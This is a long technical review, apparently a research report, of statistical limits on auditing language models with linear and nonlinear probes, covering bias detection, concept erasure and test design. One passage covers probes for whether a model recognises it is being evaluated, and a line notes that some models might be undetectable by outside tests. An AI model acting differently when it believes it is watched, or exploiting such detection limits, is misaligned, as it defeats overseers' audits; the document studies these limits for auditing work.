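To test the theory on real activations, the researchers wrote sentence templates and filled them with 44 professions, 20 character traits and 20 activities. They studied gender, race, religion and age, reducing each attribute to a contrast between two groups, such as Christian and Muslim. They made matched pairs by putting, for example, "man" in one copy of a sentence and "woman" in the other, and made neutral sentences by using "person" or "individual" instead. Each attribute had 340 pairs and 680 neutral sentences. The models were Google's BERT, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of GPT-2.

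All 24 combinations of model and attribute reached a perfect AUC on matched pairs, even though their separation varied almost fivefold, from 8.3 for gender in Qwen to 39.8 for age in the largest GPT-2. For mixtures with 90 marked sentences in 300, the law predicts an AUC of 0.754 or 0.755 in every combination. The measured values were between 0.67 and 0.73, or 0.03 to 0.08 below the prediction, as expected for a probe that has to learn its weights from a few hundred sentences.

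Hai and Li then varied the marked share over nine values. For each combination, they used the separation measured on the matched pairs to predict the whole curve of AUC against marked share. The average error along a curve was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst, gender in BERT. The AUC rose with the marked share in all 24 combinations, apart from dips of at most 0.010 that were within the noise.

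This is good evidence that dilution by neutral text explains the low scores, but it is a weak test of the geometry. For any separation above 6.6 the predicted curve stays within 0.005 of 1 − (1 − ε)²/2, so a researcher who had never measured the separations could have made nearly the same predictions. When Hai and Li instead chose the separation that best fitted each curve, they got values between 3 and 8.4 in 22 of the 24 cases, well below the measured ones. (In the other two, the fit ran into the upper end of the search range.)

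With 30% of sentences marked, combinations with a larger measured separation tended to have a higher AUC (rank correlation 0.85), even though the law predicts practically no difference between them. This is probably because widely separated clusters are easier to learn from a small sample. The law leaves out this effect because it describes a probe that already has the best weights.

The neutral sentences lay roughly halfway between the groups in 22 combinations, as assumed. But for religion in two of the GPT-2 models, the neutral cluster lay beyond one of the marked clusters. Hai and Li have a version of the law for this case and say that the effects on the two middle terms partly cancel, but they hardly cancel at such large separations. For GPT-2 Large, their measured values give an AUC of about 0.57 along the direction that best separates the groups, whereas the trained probe scored 0.716.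 The probe presumably used another direction, in which the neutral sentences fall in the middle.

The choice of layer mattered too, but only in the mixtures. In GPT-2 Small and BERT, the last layer was never the best, and switching to the best layer raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.060. In five of the eight combinations, the best layer was the first or second. This makes sense when the signal consists of particular words, because the early layers stay closest to the words. An auditor looking for a more abstract signal could not assume that the same layers would be best.

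Artificial data allowed a stricter check because the researchers knew the true separation. With the best weights given in advance, the law matched the measured AUC to within 0.006 in 35 combinations of separation and marked share. Trained probes did worse near the detection threshold, where they needed 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical marked share for the test to succeed half the time. Because the threshold shrinks with the square root of the sample size, offsetting that difference would take between four and six times as much data.

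### Reworded sentences

Template sentences are unusually uniform, which makes the clusters tighter. Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the matched pairs and kept the 208 pairs that still contained the group words. On three of the models, the AUC stayed between 0.984 and 1.000, but the separations fell to roughly half their earlier values or less. For gender in Qwen, the separation fell from 8.3 to 2.8.

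At 2.8, the separation again affects what share of the texts must be marked. Under the exact law, about 12.7% of 300 texts must be marked for the test to reach 80% power, instead of 8.7%. An auditor who measured the separation on templates and then audited ordinary prose would overestimate the power of her test. The paraphrases were still short sentences that name a group outright, so the separation could be even smaller for subtler cues.

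### Probes that are not linear

If the likelihood-ratio argument is right, nonlinear classifiers cannot recover the signal that neutral text dilutes. The researchers tested this by repeating the experiments with a small neural network and a kernel classifier, which draws curved boundaries by comparing each text with the training examples. On artificial mixtures, neither did better than the law predicts. On the language models, they tested 72 combinations of model, attribute and marked share. The kernel classifier's AUC was typically 0.068 lower than the linear probe's, and the neural network's was 0.015 lower. The kernel classifier never beat the linear probe by more than 0.005. The network did so in four cases, by at most 0.035. The linear probe detected the attribute in 69 of the 72 cases, the network in 53 and the kernel classifier in 46.

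A more flexible classifier can fit more noise, so with 300 sentences, overfitting can easily hurt it more than the flexibility helps. Three of the network's four gains were on BERT, where the linear probes fell furthest below the theoretical maximum. Hai and Li suggest using a nonlinear probe as a diagnostic, since a linear probe has not yet reached its limit if a nonlinear one beats it.

These results concern attributes that can be identified from single words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which reviews the idea that models store concepts as directions in their activations, describes a kernel probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A linear probe's failure to find a property is therefore weaker evidence of absence when the property involves relations between words than when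 it depends on a single word.

Curvature might also limit a linear probe. If the clusters lie on the surface of a sphere, the probe responds to the straight-line distance between them, which is at most the sphere's diameter. For example, two cities on opposite sides of the Earth are about 20,000 km apart over the surface but only 12,700 km apart through the middle. If the sphere has radius R and the scores vary by σ along the line between the clusters, the best AUC for a linear probe is at most about Φ(√2 R/σ). When R equals σ, that is 0.92, however far apart the clusters are along the surface.

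In simulations with noise in every direction, a classifier that followed the surface did almost no better than the linear probe, although in principle it could. Even a method that knew the exact sphere and measured distances along it scored 0.934, compared with 0.933 for the linear probe, because the noise had also blurred the positions on the surface. Hai and Li could measure curvature only with errors of 20 to 30%, so they draw no precise conclusions about the curvature of real language models.

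A linear probe can also lose accuracy because the direction that encodes gender overlaps with one that encodes something else, such as topic. If ρ is the correlation between the two directions and topic varies much more than the noise, the effective separation drops from s to s√(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.8 reduces a separation of 2 to 1.2, and the best AUC from 0.92 to 0.80. A probe that points along the gender direction does even worse, because variation in topic adds noise to every score. The best probe tilts away from the topic direction, which avoids that noise but loses some of the gender signal.

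### Gender signals in "neutral" sentences

Counting marked sentences assumes that the others contain no information about gender. A sentence about a nurse or a carpenter may contain some even if it only mentions "a person". Hai and Li took 160 neutral sentences about 16 professions and labelled each one by whether women or men dominate the profession in US labour statistics. Probes they had trained on the marked sentences to tell "woman" from "man" predicted these labels with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the model. Probes trained directly on the neutral sentences reached an AUC of 1.000 in all six models.

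In the main experiments this could not affect the results, because Hai and Li had given the neutral sentences random labels. In a natural collection, the labels may well follow the stereotype. When they made the neutral sentences' labels match the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as marked sentences became rare, instead of falling to 0.5 as it had before.

An auditor who counts words like "she" and "husband" can therefore underestimate how many of her sentences carry a signal. She may also misread a positive result. An AUC of 0.65 on text with hardly any marked sentences could mean that the model associates professions with genders, which is the kind of bias she is looking for. A positive result on marked sentences alone would show only that the model distinguishes "man" from "woman", as any competent language model must.

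### A test that passes the threshold

Hai and Li state their threshold as a limit on every test with the chosen error rates, but in their proof they calculate the power of only one test, which compares the measured AUC with a cutoff. The proof holds for any probe, since no probe can exceed the best AUC. It does not cover tests that combine the scores and labels of a whole batch in other ways. The likelihood-ratio argument does not extend the proof to those tests, because it concerns the ranking of single texts.

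A counterexample calculated for this report shows that the gap matters. Suppose the probe already has the best weights, the separation is 10, and the auditor has 300 held-out texts, with equal numbers of each label and 3% of them marked. The nine or so marked texts score near 5 or −5. The 291 or so neutral texts score around zero, and usually none of them is much beyond 3 in either direction.

The expected AUC is 0.530. To keep false alarms at 5%, the auditor reports a detection only if the measured AUC exceeds 0.555, which happens about 22% of the time. The AUC test reaches 80% power when 8.7% of the texts are marked, and the share in this case is far lower.

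Suppose she uses a different rule. She picks the five texts whose scores are furthest from zero, predicts "woman" for each positive score and "man" for each negative one, and reports a detection if all five predictions match the labels. If scores and labels are unrelated, each prediction is right half the time, so all five are right about one time in 32, a false-alarm rate of about 3% however the scores are distributed.

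If the signal is present, the five most extreme texts are nearly always marked, and their labels match. The main risk, with a probability of about 5%, is that fewer than five of the 300 texts are marked. Allowing for lucky matches and the occasional extreme neutral text, the rule's power is about 96%. With the same probe and texts, it has fewer false alarms than the AUC test and more than four times the power.

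The AUC does so badly because it uses every text's rank. By the likelihood ratio, a text that scores 5 has a probability above 99.9% of being labeled "woman", while a text that scores 1 has a probability of 50% to several decimal places. Yet a text that scores 1 ranks above roughly 84% of the others, so its label affects the AUC about two-thirds as much as the label of the highest-scoring text. All 291 neutral texts add noise of this kind, which makes the signal from the nine marked texts harder to detect, whereas the rule of five makes almost no use of the neutral texts.

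*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) had already proved the general point. It studies measurements that are symmetric around zero except for a small fraction with a positive shift. The auditor's data take this form if she reverses the sign of each score labeled "man". Neutral scores remain symmetric around zero, and marked ones average s/2.

Arias-Castro and Wang's "tail-run test" sorts the measurements from largest to smallest, ignoring sign, and counts how many are positive before the first negative one. The rule of five requires this count to be at least five. They prove that a standard test based on adding up ranks becomes powerless in large samples if ε√n tends to zero, however large the shift is, but the tail-run test can still succeed. In simulations with a million measurements, 16 of them shifted, the tail-run test detected strong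 shifts and the rank test did not.

*Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem* (Huang, 2020) proves the same for the AUC statistic itself. The task is to detect whether treated patients differ from a control group when the treatment helps only a small share of them. The AUC test again fails if ε√n tends to zero, but a test that counts how many treated patients have values above every control patient's can still succeed.

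The gap between the two kinds of test therefore widens as the sample grows. With 10,000 texts and a separation of 10, the AUC test needs about 145 marked texts for 80% power, while the rule of five needs fewer than ten.

Auditors already use tests of this type. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) test whether a trained model reveals which examples were in its training data. They toss a coin for each of many test examples to decide whether to include it, train the model once, and score every example. They then guess that the highest-scoring examples were included and the lowest-scoring ones were left out, and don't guess about the rest. If the model revealed nothing, the number of correct guesses would be distributed like the number of heads in as many coin tosses as there were guesses. More correct guesses than chance would plausibly produce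 show that the model leaks information, and their number gives a lower limit on how much. In an audit of an image classifier, this lower limit was 1.8, while the mathematical guarantee set an upper limit of 4 on the same scale.

### What belongs to the data and what to the statistic

Looking only at the most extreme scores works poorly when the separation is small. At a separation of 2, with 16.5% of 300 texts marked, the AUC test has 80% power and the rule of five has only about 26%. At this separation, marked texts score around 1 or −1, as do many neutral texts, and even the most extreme scores often belong to neutral texts.

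For weak signals the AUC is in fact close to the best statistic there is. After the auditor multiplies scores by labels, marked texts have a shift of s/2, so their separability is also about s/2 when s is small. Putting this into the formula for weak traces from the previous section gives the smallest share that the best possible test can detect:

ε ≈ 2 × (z(a) + z(b)) / (s√n)

The AUC threshold uses 2.05 instead of 2, so no other test could reduce the required share by more than about 2%. When the clusters overlap heavily, an auditor below Hai and Li's threshold has too little data, and a better analysis will not help.

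When the clusters are widely separated, most of the limit comes from the choice of statistic. At a separation of 10 and with 300 texts, the AUC test reaches 80% power only if 8.7% of the texts are marked, while the rule of five needs about 2%, or six texts. The data also impose a limit, because if 0.5% of texts are marked, there is a 22% chance that a sample of 300 contains none, and then no test can detect anything. One or two marked texts would not be convincing either, because their labels could easily match by chance.

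An auditor who doesn't know the separation can use a statistic between the two extremes. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) describes one that measures how often the highest value in a group comes from a treated subject, across all possible groups of a given size. With groups of two, this is almost the same as the AUC. Larger groups put more weight on the highest values, and the statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed using them to find treatments with a large effect on a few people.

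Arias-Castro and Wang's main proposal is a test that tries every group size, so the auditor doesn't have to choose one. For each size k, she takes the k most extreme texts, subtracts the number of wrong predictions from the number of right ones, and divides by √k. She then uses the largest result. The test resembles higher criticism, and in very large samples both detect any signal above the Ingster–Donoho–Jin boundary. In smaller samples it loses more power than higher criticism, partly because it uses only the order of the scores and not their values.

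The same choice arises within a single text. Kramár and colleagues built probes that use only the highest-scoring tokens, and another that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Averaging over a window reduces the noise from single tokens without diluting the signal from a short harmful passage with the rest of the text.

The choice of statistic also matters for the auditor whose hundred sentences gave an AUC of 0.55. If the separation is large, a true AUC of 0.55 corresponds to about five marked sentences. With an ideal probe, the rule of five would detect that signal about 70% of the time, compared with 22% for her AUC test. But she would have to choose the rule before looking at the labels. If she tried the AUC test first and used the rule of five only when that test found nothing, her chance of a false alarm would be higher than with either test alone.

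## Why a real probe needs more than the best possible test

The AUC law and the figures for the rule of five assume an ideal probe, which already gives every activation the right weight. An auditor has to learn the weights from labelled sentences, and in Hai and Li's artificial data this more than doubled the share of marked texts she would need. She also has to choose a kind of probe, and may choose one that doesn't suit the signal. Her test also has to finish in a reasonable time. A real audit can therefore miss a signal well above the theoretical limit.

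### The cost of not knowing the direction

Suppose the auditor has 150 sentences about women and 150 about men, all of which name the group. If she knows the direction in which the two classes' activations differ, she can score each sentence along it and compare the class averages. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/150), or 0.115. With 5% false alarms and 80% power, the smallest separation she can detect is 2.49 × 0.115, or about 0.29.

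If she does not know the direction, she can average each activation within each class and measure the distance between the two lists of averages. Suppose there are d activations, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and n sentences in total. Even if the classes are identical, chance makes the two averages of each activation differ, by 4/n on average after squaring. The squared distance between the lists is then about 4d/n. She can subtract this amount because she knows it in advance, but she cannot subtract the random variation around it, which has a standard deviation of √(2d) × 4/n. A true separation of s adds s² to the squared distance, so it stands out only if s² is a few times larger than that variation. Taking the square root gives

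smallest detectable separation ≈ constant × d^(1/4) / √n

*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) shows that no test can improve on this for two normal classes with the same spread if the difference between them could lie in any direction. The distance test, a version of Harold Hotelling's 1931 test, is the best possible in the worst case.

| Activations (d) | Smallest detectable separation with 300 sentences | Sentences needed for a separation of 0.5 |
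|---|---|---|
| Any number, direction known | 0.29 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 260 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 650 |
| 768 | 1.17 | 1,650 |
| 4,000 | 1.74 | 3,650 |

With the 768 activations of GPT-2 Small, an auditor who does not know the direction needs about 17 times as much data as one who does. With 300 sentences, the auditor who does not know it can only just detect a separation of 1.17, at which an ideal probe would have an AUC of 0.80.

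A positive control can supply the direction. If the auditor learns the weights from matched pairs and keeps them fixed, she can test new sentences with one score each, and the number of activations no longer matters. If the learned direction has correlation c with the true one, the separation shrinks from s to cs. With 768 activations, this test still beats the distance test if c is above about 0.25. But if c is zero, it does no better than chance, however much data she has.

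The table is optimistic because it assumes that the auditor knows how the activations vary and correlate. With 768 activations, she would have to estimate 295,296 variances and correlations from the same few hundred sentences. Kim and colleagues prove that Hotelling's test with estimated correlations is still optimal if there are far more items than activations. The test loses power when the two numbers are comparable, and the auditor cannot compute it at all with 768 activations and 300 sentences. Statisticians have developed versions for this case that ignore the correlations, but it is an open question whether any test can match the table's figures when the correlations are unknown. Rege (2024) also proves worst-case limits on probing in high dimensions in *The Probe Paradigm*, and warns that a comprehensive audit may be hard even with full access to a model's internals.

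### Detecting a difference is easier than classifying

A probe that has to label new sentences needs even more data. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, an early draft of the same work, give a formula for the accuracy of a linear classifier that has learned its direction from n items, half from each class. It amounts to replacing the true separation s with

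effective separation = s / √(1 + 4d/(n s²))

With 768 activations, 300 training sentences and a separation of 1, the effective separation is 0.30. The classifier is right about 56% of the time, compared with 69% for an ideal one. It would need about 25,000 training sentences to come within one percentage point of the ideal.

To learn the direction well, the auditor needs s² to be large compared with d/n. To detect that the classes differ, she only needs it to be large compared with √d/n, which is much smaller when there are many activations. She can therefore easily detect a difference with far too little data to classify sentences well. With a separation of 0.2 and 768 activations, the distance test reaches 80% power with about 10,300 sentences. A classifier trained on all of them would label only 51.4% of new sentences correctly.

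### What an accuracy test loses

Many researchers train a classifier on part of the data and check whether its accuracy on the rest is better than chance, instead of measuring the distance between the classes directly. Neuroscientists often do this to find out whether a brain region responds differently to two kinds of sound. Classification is a harder problem than detecting a difference, so this approach might seem wasteful.

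For two normal classes with a weak separation, Kim and colleagues find that the loss is modest. If the number of activations is comparable to the number of items, the power of each test is about

distance test: Φ(n s² / √(32d) − z(a))

accuracy test: Φ(n s² / √(32πd) − z(a))

where a is the false-alarm rate. The number of items, the number of activations and the separation enter both formulas in the same way. The only difference is the factor of π under the square root, which means that the accuracy test needs √π, or about 1.77, times as many items for the same power.

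Their general formula separates two sources of this loss. Training on half the data and testing on the other half multiplies the number of items needed by 1.41. Counting correct answers multiplies it by another 1.25, because yes-or-no answers carry less information than scores. Using the AUC of the held-out scores avoids most of the second loss, since for weak signals it needs only about 2% more data than comparing the average scores. With 300 sentences and 768 activations, an auditor could detect a separation of about 1.4 with the AUC and 1.6 with accuracy, compared with 1.17 for the distance test.

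*Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) describes a test that uses the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of counting correct answers. In large samples with a fixed number of measurements, it has the same power against small differences as Hotelling's test.

Accuracy tests can do worse in small samples. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, simulated studies with 40 samples and 23 measurements per sample, a realistic size for brain imaging. Tests that compared the class averages generally had more power than tests based on accuracy, especially for signals of medium strength. One reason is that accuracy on a few items can take only a few values. If an auditor has 20 held-out sentences, guessing gets at least 14 right 5.8% of the time and at least 15 right 2.1% of the time. To keep false alarms below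 5%, she has to require 15, which makes the false alarm rate less than half of what she would accept and reduces the test's power.

Testing a classifier on its training items avoids splitting the data. But with enough activations, it scores 100% on shuffled labels as well as real ones, so its training accuracy cannot show a difference, however large.

Kim and colleagues still recommend classifiers for complicated data, such as photographs of two species of beetle, where nobody can say in advance what the difference will look like. They prove that if a classifier's true accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed margin, an accuracy test will almost certainly detect the difference once the sample is large enough. When an auditor can specify the difference she is looking for, they recommend a test designed for it.

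### How noise creates separation

An auditor who wants to predict the power of her test needs to estimate the separation between the two classes. The measured distance between the class averages tends to be too large, because chance alone puts them about √(4d/n) apart for d activations and n items. With 768 activations and 300 items, this is 3.2. Hai and Li calculated the distance on artificial data with those dimensions and a true separation of zero, and got 3.24.

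The estimated separation of 3.24 came entirely from noise, as there was nothing to detect. If the separation really were 3.24, an ideal probe would have an AUC of 0.99, and according to the exact AUC law, 300 held-out texts would be enough for 80% power if about 12% of them were marked. An auditor who planned her audit with this estimate would wrongly treat a null result as strong evidence that the property is absent.

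Hai and Li avoid this with a method called cross-fitting. They split the items into two halves and calculate the difference between the class averages in each half. They then multiply the two differences for each activation and add up the products, with an adjustment for correlations. A real difference has the same sign in both halves, so its product is positive. Chance differences in the two halves are independent, so their products are negative as often as positive and tend to cancel. They average the result over four random splits and take the square root as the estimated separation. On the same artificial data, the estimate was 0.50.

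The estimate was not zero because the cancellation is not exact. By a rough calculation, the sum of products from a single split varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.74. An estimate of 0.50 corresponds to a sum of only 0.25, so in a sample of this size it is not evidence of separation. In Hai and Li's tests with many activations per item, the typical error was 8% for the cross-fitted estimate and 75% for the simple one.

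The correction matters most for weak signals. If the true separation were 10, with 768 activations and 300 items, noise would raise the simple estimate only to about 10.5.

### When the auditor needs more data than the model did

The same difficulty may be more severe in a privacy audit. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a particular person's record was in a dataset. The dataset has n records with d measurements each. Its owner publishes the average record, a much simpler output than a trained model, after adding noise of size ρ, measured in units of the spread between records.

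A record that went into the average is slightly closer to it than a new record from the same population. The difference is too small to detect from one measurement, but the evidence adds up over many. An auditor who knows the population exactly can succeed if d is at least on the order of n + n²ρ².

A real auditor has to learn about the population from reference records, which are extra records from the same source. If she already knows how the measurements vary and correlate, she needs only about 1/ρ² of them, or n if that is smaller. If she does not, Haghifam and colleagues prove that she needs at least on the order of n + n²ρ². Ignoring constant factors, for n = 1,000 records and noise of ρ = 0.5, she needs 4 reference records in the first case and 251,000 in the second, about 250 times the size of the original dataset. The larger requirement applies even if she would accept a power of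 51% and a false-alarm rate of 49%.

The attacks auditors use in practice, including the privacy audit with one training run in the previous section, need roughly as many reference records as training records, or fewer. These attacks typically use the reference records only to set the decision threshold, so more records would not help. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that current audits may underestimate how much a model reveals. Their proof applies to averages of normally distributed data, with noise that has the same correlations as the data. The size of the effect for language models is unknown.

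### Two classes with the same average

More data will not help a linear probe if the signal is in a form that a weighted sum cannot use. Suppose an activation is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes, but its standard deviation is 1 for sentences about men and 2 for sentences about women.

Both distributions are symmetric around zero, so a linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5. A test that ignores the sign has an AUC of 0.70, because values far from zero are more likely to come from sentences about women. If the test labels every value beyond 1.36 in either direction "woman", it is right 66% of the time. With 100 independent activations of this kind, the sum of their squares would average 100 for men and 400 for women, with standard deviations of 14 and 57. An auditor could then label almost every sentence correctly from this sum, while every linear probe would still have an AUC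 of 0.5.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that if the classes have the same average activations, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss (the penalty for wrong answers) than is possible by giving the same answer every time. The theorem covers every convex loss, meaning one for which the penalty for the average of several scores is never more than the average of their penalties. Logistic loss, the usual choice for training probes, is convex.

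For any linear predictor, the average score over a class equals the score the predictor would give to the class's average activations. Both classes have the same average activations, so they also have the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over each class is at least the loss at that average score. The predictor's loss is therefore at least as high as that of a constant predictor that gives every sentence that score.

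When the two classes are equally common, the best constant prediction is 50%, which has a logistic loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. If the class averages are equal, a logistic probe with unlimited data would set all its weights to zero and make this prediction. Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse, that if no linear predictor beats a constant one under logistic loss, the class averages must be equal. Training a logistic probe therefore in effect tests whether the class averages differ.

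Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to remove a property such as gender from a model's activations. Their method changes the activations as little as possible while making the class averages equal. If an auditor then trains a logistic probe on the same data, its AUC must be 0.5. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this result would be no evidence that the method has removed the property from new data.

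### What equal averages do not rule out

The theorem is about loss, so it does not limit accuracy in the same way. Suppose two activations, each either 0 or 1, follow the XOR pattern. They are equal in one class, which contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), and different in the other, which contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both classes average (0.5, 0.5), yet a linear rule that separates (0, 0) from the other three points classifies three of the four correctly, an accuracy of 75%.

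Logistic training would not find this rule. The one point the rule misclassifies, (1, 1), is three times as far from the line as the others, and logistic loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If each point's score is the sum of its activations minus 0.5, the average loss is 0.78, which is higher than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%.

He and colleagues note that a linear score can also have an AUC above 0.5 when both classes have the same average score. Suppose every sentence about a man scores 0, while 80% of sentences about women score 1 and the other 20% score −4. Both classes average zero, but the AUC is 0.8. A logistic probe fitted to this score would give it no weight and do no better than chance. An auditor would see the difference in a plot of the scores.

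The averages can also be equal overall but different within subgroups. He and colleagues studied activations from chest X-rays that a hospital might share for diagnosing collapsed lungs. The activations can also reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, which the hospital may want to keep private. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of other patients, and a score adds 1 for a collapsed lung and subtracts 0.6 for a tube. The average score is 0.2 with or without a tube, but among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube score 0.6 lower. He and colleagues applied Belrose's method to activations from real X-rays. Afterward, an attack that used only the activations predicted tubes less well than the diagnosis alone did, but they could still detect tubes when they compared patients with the same diagnosis.

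A later classifier can also make the property detectable again. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a linear classifier can leak a property that linear probes cannot find if it has three or more possible answers, but not if it has two. In the earlier example, a classifier that sorts activations into low, middle and high, with boundaries at −1.36 and 1.36, puts 83% of the sentences about men in the middle group but 50% of those about women.

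A probe that uses squares and products of activations could detect differences in spread and patterns like XOR, which a linear probe can miss. The nonlinear probes in Hai and Li's experiments gained little, but there the class averages differed, so a linear probe was already suitable. For 768 activations, there are 295,296 squares and products. If they behaved like independent activations, the smallest detectable separation would rise by a factor of about 4.4 under the d^(1/4) rule, and the auditor would need about 20 times as much data to detect the original separation. She can avoid needing most of this extra data if she has a specific suspicion. For instance, to check whether one class is more spread out overall, she can reduce each sentence to the sum of its squared activations and test that one number.

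### Signals that take too long to find

An auditor with enough data and a suitable kind of test may still be unable to carry out the test. The standard example is the planted clique problem. In a network of n people, each pair are friends with probability ½, but someone may have secretly chosen a group and made all its members friends with one another. The task is to decide from the list of friendships whether this happened.

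In a purely random network of n people, the largest group of mutual friends has at most about 2 log₂ n members, which is about 40 when n is a million. The expected number of groups of 40 arising by chance is about 2⁻¹⁴², so if you found one, someone almost certainly planted it. The total variation distance between networks with and without a planted group of 40 is almost 1. But there are about 10¹⁹² ways to choose 40 people from a million, and checking them all would take far too long, as would the cleverer searches that exist.

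A quick test is to count all the friendships. In a random network of a million people, the total varies with a standard deviation of about 354,000. A planted group of 40 adds about 390 friendships, which the auditor would never notice. To reach 80% power with 5% false alarms, the group needs about 1,900 members. Better methods can find somewhat smaller groups, but every known fast method needs a group whose size is at least proportional to √n, which is 1,000 here. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

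The planted clique conjecture holds that this gap is real, and it had not been refuted as of late 2026. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) reports that decades of effort have produced no fast algorithm for groups much smaller than √n. Researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms fail on groups that small, including those that use only statistical averages of the data and those that compute simple polynomials from it. This is considerable evidence for the conjecture, but a new kind of algorithm could still refute it. A proof would be very hard to find because it would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open problem in computer science.

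*Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) builds an encryption scheme that relies partly on the conjecture. It states the conjecture for groups of size n^δ, for some δ below ½. Under this version, no algorithm can have a power more than ⅓ above its false-alarm rate if it runs within a time limit slightly more generous than the usual definition of "fast". The conjecture therefore allows fast tests that are better than chance but rules out reliable ones.

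Similar gaps appear in problems closer to probing. If a property shifts the averages of a few activations, the auditor can test each activation separately and combine the results with higher criticism, which takes little computation. If the property only makes a few activations vary together, without shifting their averages, she has to find the right combination. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten activations out of 768. Statisticians call this search sparse principal component analysis. If the planted clique conjecture is true, some versions of it have no fast solution even when the data contain enough information.

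Under cryptographic assumptions, which are also unproved, there are models that no efficient outside test can distinguish from safe ones.

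## Results that look like chance, or like success, for the wrong reason

The limits described so far apply to an auditor who reads her test correctly. She can also make two mistakes that more data will not correct. She can get 50% accuracy from a test with ample power because a threshold is in the wrong place, or get a high AUC because her two groups of texts differ in a way unrelated to the model.

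### A threshold in the wrong place

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 logic problems to a small language model (0.6 billion parameters). Each problem listed some premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model had to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if not. Half the conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not". The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

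A language model gives every possible next token a score before it answers. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for NO from the score for YES. This margin was positive for every problem, so the model always answered YES, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, below which the model would answer NO. The researchers fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 argument structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose to 81%. A threshold at the median margin was just as accurate, and setting it requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid.

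The margins for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart. For two bell curves with that separation, the best possible accuracy is Φ(0.86), or about 80.5%, so the new threshold was practically optimal. A probe on the model's activations had an AUC of 0.964, so the margin had already lost some information, but the misplaced threshold caused most of the loss in accuracy.

The threshold error also depends on the prompt. When the researchers added four solved examples, the average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the ranking of the problems changed much less. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. An auditor who measures accuracy with one prompt may therefore learn more about the prompt than about the model.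 AUC avoids this problem, but she needs the scores to calculate it. She cannot tell valid conclusions from invalid ones using the answers alone, because all 1,200 are "YES".

In the same study, a model with 8 billion parameters had an accuracy of 84.8%, lower than the 93.2% of a model half its size, because 113 of its answers contained neither YES nor NO and counted as wrong. Using the margins with a fitted threshold gave 94.2%.

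### Reversed signs

Moving the threshold does not help if the scores rank the items backwards. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with the arbitrary labels "B" and "A", the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt. The margin ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Reversing its sign would give an AUC of 0.97, but without that reversal, no threshold could raise accuracy much above 50%.

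Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a less extreme case. They built probes to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. For each model, they took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the average difference in activations as the probe's direction. They then tested the probes on 100 real chatbot conversations and 100 questions from an honesty benchmark. In Nemotron3-49B, probing the last token gave an AUC near chance in all but the earliest layers. Averaging the probe's scores over all the tokens gave an AUC of about 0.3 in the middle layers.

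For 200 prompts, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 0.041, so 0.3 is almost five standard deviations below chance. A one-sided test for values above 0.5 would miss this. A two-sided test detects it but is slightly less sensitive to values above 0.5, because the threshold for 5% false alarms rises from 1.645 to 1.96 standard deviations. The auditor cannot avoid this loss of sensitivity by choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the result, because that would double the test's false-alarm rate.

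Heidari and colleagues conclude that the separation is real but that its sign depends on the benchmark, since a threshold fitted on mathematics and trivia questions gave below-chance accuracy on the honesty questions. This is a reason to doubt that the probe detects testing as such, because a general "this is a test" signal should point the same way on every benchmark. Differences in topic, style and length need not, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompts differed in all three. They also tried random directions, which gave AUCs near 0.5. This makes a fluke of the activations unlikely but does not rule out a difference in topic, and they ran the control only on the last token. An auditor who averaged an AUC of 0.7 on one benchmark with 0.3 on another would get 0.5 and miss the separation on both.

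An AUC below 0.5 can also arise without any signal. Suppose an auditor has 50 sentences about women and 50 about men, and tests each one with a probe trained on the other 99. If the activations are uninformative, the probe can learn only which class is more common in its training data. Leaving out a sentence about a woman leaves 49 about women and 50 about men, so the probe predicts "man". It likewise predicts "woman" for every sentence about a man, so its accuracy is zero. The auditor can prevent this by leaving out one sentence of each class at a time.

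### What the text alone gives away

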